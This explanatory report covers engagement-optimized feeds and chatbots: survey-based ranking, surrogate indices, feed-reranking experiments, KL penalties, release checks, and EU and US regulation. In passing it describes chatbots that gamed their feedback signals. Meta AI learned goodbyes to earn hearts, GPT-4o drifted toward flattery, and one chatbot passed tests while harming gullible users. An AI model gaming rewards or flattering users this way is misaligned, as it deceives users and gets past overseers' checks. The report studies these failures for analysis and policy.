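Each day, in a random share of viewing sessions, Meta asks viewers to rate a video from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers reweight the answers to allow for who was asked and who replied, and reduce each one to a yes or a no. They then train a small model to predict the answer for any viewer and video from the main ranking model's predictions and other information about both. Meta gives a modest boost in the ranking to videos that probably match a viewer's interests and moves down those that probably don't.

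Meta used to infer people's interests from their behaviour with a simple rule. When the rule identified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

This is good evidence that the model can predict survey answers well enough to improve them on a live feed. It is weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because Meta judged the feed partly by the same survey question it had used to train the model. Meta also counted higher retention as a success, though people can keep returning to a product for bad reasons.

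Training on answers to the question also rewards a feed as much for creating an interest as for finding one. Mira, who became curious about a celebrity feud because her app showed it to her, could truthfully answer that the next feud video matches her interests perfectly.

A predicted survey answer is still a proxy, and it can fail like the old one. Suppose the true match between viewer and video varies as much from video to video as the model's error does, and both follow a bell curve. For videos that score 3 points above the mean, the true match is then only 1.5 points above the mean on average, and the rest is error. Picking high scorers still helps the viewer, but if creators learn what makes the model overrate a video, they can keep raising their scores without improving the match.

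Meta's daily surveys give some protection because engineers can compare the model's predictions with new answers about the current feed. But the surveys can't reach people who have left, and users who realize that their answers affect the feed may start answering strategically, as some listeners did with likes in the music-player experiment.

Asking people about their values instead of single videos could produce feeds that do little more than echo their tastes. Ziv Epstein led the study that found X's feed ran against users' values, and his team has built a browser extension that reorders the feed by the values people say they hold. He warns in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that such reordering carries this risk. Milli and colleagues found a similar risk when they re-sorted tweets by stated preference.

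### Predicting a year from two weeks

A survey answer describes the last video, but a company would rather know whether a change leaves people satisfied a year later. To avoid running every A/B test for a year, it can use the method in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019), which combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. An analyst takes past users with a full year of records and fits a model that predicts, say, how many days they were active that year from what they did in the first two weeks. She then runs a new two-week test, applies the model to everyone in it, and compares the average prediction for the two groups.

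The comparison gives the right long-term effect only if the short-term measures capture all of it. Two people with the same measures over the first two weeks must have the same expected outcome for the year, whichever version they used. The relationship between the two-week measures and the yearly outcome must also be the same for people in the new test as it was for the earlier users.

Suppose each extra weekly visit in the first two weeks has been associated with ten more active days over the year. A new version adds half a visit a week, so the index predicts a gain of five days. But the version gets those visits by sending more notifications, and users' irritation later reduces activity by eight days without affecting anything the analyst measured, so the true effect is a loss of three days. Recording how many people mute notifications might reveal the problem, if they do so in the first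 two weeks.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. But nobody was retraining the programme to raise the index. A recommender trained on such an index would learn any way of increasing early visits, including ways that have no effect on visits during the rest of the year. At Meta AI, heart reactions had been associated with return visits, but training the assistant to get more hearts taught it to say goodbye.

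The index is therefore safer as a check on new versions than as a training target. Even then, a company needs to run some tests for the full year to find out whether the old link still holds.

### Moving hostile posts down

Outside researchers can't change what X trains on, but they can use a browser extension to reorder the feed before a user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged those that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

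The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra flagged posts to other people's. Each group had its own control group.

Pushing the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. At the end, this group felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than its control group did, on a 100-point scale (interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who got extra flagged posts felt 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

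The two effects are surprisingly similar, given that the second group's exposure rose by only 23%. The added posts agreed with the reader's politics, which may have given them a stronger effect. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ a lot.

It is less clear whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent on X, or in the share of posts people liked or reposted. Science published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. If people saw fewer posts, they could give fewer likes while liking the same share of posts, but that wouldn't explain the different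 results for time.

In a longer experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). People did spend less time on those sites and saw fewer ads, which gives a company paid by advertisers a reason to leave such posts up.

One week is also too short to show whether the change in feelings lasts. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says the effects might fade or build up over time.

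### Five rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension altered Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. It gave each person either the usual feeds or one of five alternatives:

- posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning moved up
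- the same, with insults and outrage moved down
- posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans replaced other political posts
- political posts likely to interest both parties replaced other political posts
- news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics appeared among the usual posts

Averaged over all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, as they felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The broader polarization index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Two of the rankings had a significant effect on the index by themselves, the one that also moved outrage down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

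The polarization result is weak evidence by itself. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the ten had really changed and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, but they were all compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five comparisons together. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is better support than this agreement.

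The title describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", but this was true only on X, where time on the site rose by about 19 seconds a day. It fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. The rise on X suggests that X's own ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people on the site.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved outrage down reduced polarization without making reported experiences significantly worse, so it looks like the best of the five.

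The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it didn't change the feeds of participants' friends. Stray and colleagues expect a change by the platform to do more, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write constructively. They would also have a reason to learn which phrases the software scores as compassionate. The trial couldn't test either effect, because they had nothing to gain from adapting their posts to a few thousand altered feeds.

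### Turning down the loudest accounts

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare three feeds over eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking tends to promote most, and one was chronological.

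Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a study in which 2,000 people used different feeds. After the election, those with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological feed, and they overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other side. A feed that gave less weight to the loudest accounts had fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed, although its ranking didn't screen for toxicity or politics.

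People with that feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Northwestern University (2026) says more cautiously that the redesign didn't hurt people's overall experience. That caution seems right because the study's supplement lists enjoyment among the exploratory outcomes, even though Brady and colleagues submitted the study as a Registered Report, in which reviewers assess the plan before researchers carry it out.

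The trial provides little evidence of how much engagement the new feed would lose. Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so someone bored by the new feed couldn't freely cut back on Bluesky and stay in the study. The engagement feed was also the researchers' own imitation of the feeds large platforms use.

### When a user asks for one thing and watches another

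Users can try to correct a feed themselves. In October 2026 Meta introduced Facebook controls that let people describe in their own words what they want to see. Language models interpret these requests, and the recommendations can change within the same session. But according to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Meta combines the requests with its existing signals. That leaves open whether a request or later behaviour should take priority when the two conflict.

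Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and she moves on, but her feed keeps showing her content about the illness. Suppose she asks for less of it, and the feed subtracts 0.3 from the score of every video about the illness. If each one she then watches adds 0.05 to those scores, watching six cancels the reduction, and she may never find out why the videos came back.

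Trattner argues that an explicit pause should be a firm rule that lasts as long as the user chose, even if she reads a related article, but that a softer request to "show less" can adapt to her behaviour.

The case for giving the request priority is strongest when a user asks to exclude a topic. Users can still search for a topic the feed wrongly keeps out, but if the feed wrongly brings it back, they see what they asked to avoid. In the two-selves model, the request is also more likely to come from the reflective self. The same rule is harder to defend for requests to see more of something, since people often ask for documentaries and then don't watch them.

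With a firm exclusion, the feed gets no reactions to the topic, so it can't detect that she has changed her mind. It has to show her a prompt asking whether she has, perhaps when the pause ends. The software may also misidentify which videos belong to the topic, so Trattner wants people to be able to see how it has interpreted a request and correct it.

Controls in a user's settings change only that user's recommendations. They don't stop staff from revising the score that everyone's feed uses, and they do nothing for people who never open the settings.

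### Limiting how far training can move a model

Developers can also limit how much damage a bad target does. A common method in training language models is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

training score = average reward − *β* × distance from the reference model

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving an answer to the reference's probability, averaged over the new model's answers. A larger *β* keeps the new model closer to the reference.

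Suppose a reference chatbot answers a question with flattery 10% of the time and candidly otherwise, and the reward wrongly scores flattery one point higher. Without a penalty, training would push flattery towards 100%. With a penalty of weight *β*, the best-scoring model's odds of flattery are *e*^(1/*β*) times the reference chatbot's. If *β* is 1, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 2.7 to 9, so the chatbot flatters 23% of the time.

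In a retraining loop, the choice of reference matters a great deal. If each round uses the original chatbot as its reference, flattery stays at 23% however many rounds there are. If each round uses the previous release, the odds multiply again every time:

| Release | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 10% |
| First | 23% |
| Second | 45% |
| Third | 69% |
| Fourth | 86% |
| Fifth | 94% |

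A penalty measured from the latest release therefore limits how fast the product drifts but not how far. A fixed reference limits both, but it also holds back improvements. An answer that deserved its extra point would also rise from 10% to only 23%.

The average distance is also a poor warning sign. Suppose training raises a chatbot's share of harmful answers from 1% to 90% for 2% of users and changes nothing for anyone else. The average KL divergence is 0.076. The general rise in flattery from 10% to 23% gives 0.073, so a company that watched only the average couldn't tell these changes apart.

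### Checking the new version

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. If a company's tests can't detect a 1% loss in quality, ten releases that each lose 1% could all pass, leaving the product 9.6% worse. Comparing the tenth release with a frozen copy of the original would reveal the loss. This is easier with chatbots than with feeds, because an old chatbot can answer today's questions, while an old feed model has no data on new videos. The judges should rate how well each version meets the original aim, without knowing which version is which, and they need to resemble the original users. If most of the remaining users are heavy viewers, a panel of current users may prefer the version that drove the others away.

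Another safeguard is to require separate scores to agree, for example by training on the lower of two reward models' scores. If each model overrates 5% of bad answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both overrate only 0.25%. But models trained on the same people's ratings tend to share mistakes. GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings and its A/B test both favoured flattery, because both recorded what users liked at the time. Scores based on different people's ratings are more useful, and a growing gap between them can reveal source shift.

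Behaviour tests check for specific faults, such as flattery or false claims of success, and staff can block a release that fails. OpenAI promised to use them this way after its model flattered users in April 2025. If 300 test conversations contain no failures, the company can be fairly confident that the true failure rate in similar conversations is below 1%. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of conversation, which is how Williams and colleagues' chatbot passed standard tests while harming gullible users.

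Repeated attempts weaken these tests. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck and staff try ten such versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. A company can reduce this risk by holding some tests back until the final decision.

The methods differ in which kinds of drift they can catch:

| Method | Target revision | Proxy failure | Source shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for distance from a fixed model | Limits the effect but doesn't identify it | Limits the effect but doesn't identify it | Limits the effect but doesn't identify it |
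| Comparison with a frozen version | Yes, if judges apply the original aim | Yes, if judges apply the original aim | Only if judges resemble the original users |
| Separate scores that must agree | Only if staff leave one score unchanged | Yes, unless the scores share the error | Only if the scores come from different people |
| Behaviour tests | Only if it causes a fault that staff test for | Only if it causes a fault that staff test for | Only if the tests also reflect current users |

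Staff who revise a target can also replace the reference model, retire the frozen version or relax a limit. Meta, for example, released a version of its chatbot characters that exceeded the company's own 65% limit on win rates. A check can block a release only if the people who want to ship it can't override the result.

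## What regulators require of engagement-based systems

A company can waive release checks it wrote itself, but regulators can make some checks compulsory. In the European Union, regulators have also begun to object to particular reaction signals.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties.

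Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Under Article 38, they must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

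The timing rule in Article 34 works better for target revision than for the other kinds of drift. Facebook could have assessed the risks of counting a significant comment as thirty likes before it launched the change. Proxy failure and source shift can happen without a launch, so a feed that retrains every few minutes can change a great deal between annual assessments while its formula stays the same.

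Article 38 doesn't guarantee users a feed free of engagement-based ranking. TikTok's feed without profiling shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, and popularity depends on other people's reactions. Users also have to find the option and keep it switched on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop undoing Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment on X suggests that even after people switch feeds, they may keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to.

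### Three findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings about how platforms hold people's attention. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. All three were still preliminary in November 2026.

| Date | Service | Main objection | Change sought in the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
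| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Adapt it, with no details given |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Make it "less engagement-oriented" |
| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Stop using viewing time and rely more on stated preferences |

The European Commission's first accusation was that TikTok features such as infinite scroll and autoplay put users into "autopilot mode" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

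The European Commission's case against Meta was similar. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that people could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook but has made no finding on them.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the November case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. Regulators had also asked for changes to recommenders in the two earlier findings, but they named a signal to remove only in the November one.

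### What the Commission says TikTok's loop does

TikTok's For You feed recommends more of one kind of video the more someone interacts with it, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. A person may watch videos about weight loss because she is anxious about her body, but the system treats her watching as a sign that she wants more.

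Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. The alleged harm comes from seeing such videos repeatedly, so removing videos that break the rules wouldn't prevent it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission says that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough because the algorithm prioritises viewing time. Officials told Martin that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. If they are right, TikTok has the conflict Trattner described between what users request and how they behave, and its algorithm gives more weight to behaviour.

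TikTok also uses "dispersion" models meant to avoid long runs of similar videos, but the Commission says they don't reduce similar recommendations enough. Users can still see many similar videos even when they are spaced out. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) puts average use of TikTok at 137 minutes a day. If each video lasts 30 seconds, that is 274 videos a day, and a limit of one in five on any theme would still allow 54 about dieting.

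TikTok's public risk report for 2025 supports the charge that it assessed the problem poorly. The company accepts that repeated exposure to permitted videos can harm well-being, but Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found no statement of how much repetition TikTok's dispersion models allow. TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium afterwards, partly because it had removed videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals are not evidence about the repetition of permitted videos. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, but not whether their feeds changed. The Commission has also seen internal documents, so TikTok may have done more than the public report shows.

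The Commission's own evidence is harder to judge. Martin reports that investigators studied some 20,000 videos and consulted mental health specialists and system designers. Officials are keeping the testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Most published field experiments on feeds measured political attitudes, so they can't fill this gap. However, the Commission is accusing TikTok of failing to assess and reduce a risk, and that legal charge doesn't require proof that the feed made a particular person ill.

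TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

### What would replace viewing time

The Commission also wants TikTok to make its controls easier to use and to test its algorithm regularly, but it hasn't explained what the tests should involve. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) suggests an independent audit with published results.

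Dropping viewing time would be a target revision ordered by a regulator, and it could go wrong in the same ways as a company's own revisions. Likes and shares would remain, and the Commission also blames likes for rabbit holes. The Zentrum points out that people sometimes like or share a video to draw attention to a cause, without wanting more videos about it. Almost everyone produces viewing time, but many people rarely press a button, so a feed trained mainly on button presses would learn more from those who press them often, which could cause source shift.

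It is also unclear whether a ban on using viewing time in ranking would cover indirect uses. YouTube and Meta train models to predict survey answers, and what people watch helps predict them. Banning this use too would make it harder to estimate what people say they want, while allowing it would let viewing time affect the ranking through the predictions.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Read literally, "solely" would permit a feed that gave engagement 99% of the weight and survey answers 1%, and its ranking would hardly differ from one based on engagement alone.

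### Fines, delays and a legal weakness

If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for TikTok depends on whether the 6% applies to TikTok's own turnover or to that of its parent company, ByteDance. Negreiro and Anaç estimate TikTok's own turnover at over €30 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum over €1.8 billion. The Zentrum uses ByteDance's turnover, which the company doesn't publish, and estimates a maximum of around €10 billion.

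A fine could come in 2027, according to The Express Tribune. The case against X suggests a longer wait, because the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine, its first under the DSA. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on rabbit holes in April 2028, not counting appeals. It can order interim measures sooner if users are at risk of serious harm.

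Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that a court may overturn the findings on addictive design. A company must be able to tell from the law what it requires before regulators punish it for not complying. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA don't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or optimization for engagement. The Commission could have published guidelines on such risks under Article 35(3), as it did for the protection of minors under Article 28, but it hasn't. Morgan thinks the findings are mainly a way to get Meta and TikTok to negotiate, since the DSA lets a company offer binding commitments instead of fighting the case.

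Morgan raised this objection in July, and it is weaker against part of the November case. The DSA explicitly tells platforms to assess their recommender systems, so TikTok had good reason to expect that it would have to measure repeated exposure. It has a better argument against the demand to stop using viewing time, because the law contains no such requirement.

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

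Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

An employer might use software to choose whom to interview, and retrain it on how well the people it hired perform. The software gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, so an early bias against one group can last, much as a feed can get stuck on the worse of two topics. Interviewing a few rejected applicants at random would help reveal the mistake. The article concerns biased outputs, which is narrower than the problem of drift. It might not apply if performance ratings gradually stopped measuring good work, but did so equally for everyone.

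Most feeds and chatbots fall outside the rule because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. The Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing, and also covers safety components of certain regulated products. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list, but the final law left them out. A general chatbot isn't high-risk unless its developer intends it for a listed use. A company that trains each version offline might also argue that no version keeps learning after release.

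Even for high-risk systems, developers don't need a new conformity assessment for changes they planned and documented in the first one. The Act originally set most of these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The DSA may apply to some chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which would bring it under Articles 34 and 35. That label fits ChatGPT's web searches better than its personal advice, so it is unclear how much of its training on user reactions those articles would cover.

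### American juries and state laws

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Negreiro and Anaç call it the first US jury verdict to hold major social media companies liable for addictive design. TikTok settled before the trial. It also reached a settlement in Alabama, which EU officials told Martin "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. Damages give companies a reason to change their products, but the award doesn't specify what a feed should optimize instead.

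California and New York passed more specific laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or the user's device to choose posts. Like Article 38, they therefore restrict personalization but could still permit a feed that ranks posts by overall popularity.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. From 1 January 2027, the law's restriction on feeds will cover everyone a platform hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult. New York's restriction takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She proposed draft rules in September 2025.

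The main constitutional question is whether choosing posts with an algorithm counts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's editorial choices about its feed as protected expression, but left open whether feeds that respond only to user behavior are also protected. A company that says its feed only gives people what they react to may therefore weaken its claim to protection. Most large feeds also demote some posts under the company's own standards, so they combine editorial choices with responses to user behavior.

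### Should holdouts be compulsory?

None of these laws specifically requires a long-term experiment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms run long-term holdouts and publish the results. With a holdout, TikTok could have reported whether its updates increased repeated exposure, instead of how many people used its controls.

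One objection is the cost of staff to keep an old version running. Limiting the rule to very large platforms would help, because they already have the users and engineers. But a holdout large enough to measure an average effect can still miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose a platform with 45 million users holds out 1% of them, and 3% of that group answer a well-being survey. Those 13,500 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.024 standard deviations. If the updates make 1% of users worse off by half a standard deviation, the average changes by only 0.005 standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting that would take about 314,000 answers from the holdout group.

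The survey would already include about 135 answers from the vulnerable 1%, more than enough to detect a change of that size if the researchers knew which answers were theirs. But identifying these people could mean linking viewing histories to information about mental health. Publishing only averages for large groups would protect people's privacy from readers of the report, but the company would still hold the data. Researchers could ask volunteers for permission, though volunteers may differ from the people most at risk.

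Companies could also game the results. They could publish only flattering measures, or let the old version deteriorate so that the new one looks better. They could also keep training both versions on shared data, which can hide harm as well as gains. To prevent this, a regulator could set the measures and the design in advance and have an independent auditor check the logs.

Safety fixes are the hardest part of such a rule. An internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg found that the company had excluded a control group of about 10% of users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to Martin. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but a compulsory holdout should not withhold protections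 like these. The rule would need an exception for safety fixes, and someone outside the company would have to decide what qualifies. Otherwise a company could exempt any change by calling it a safety fix.
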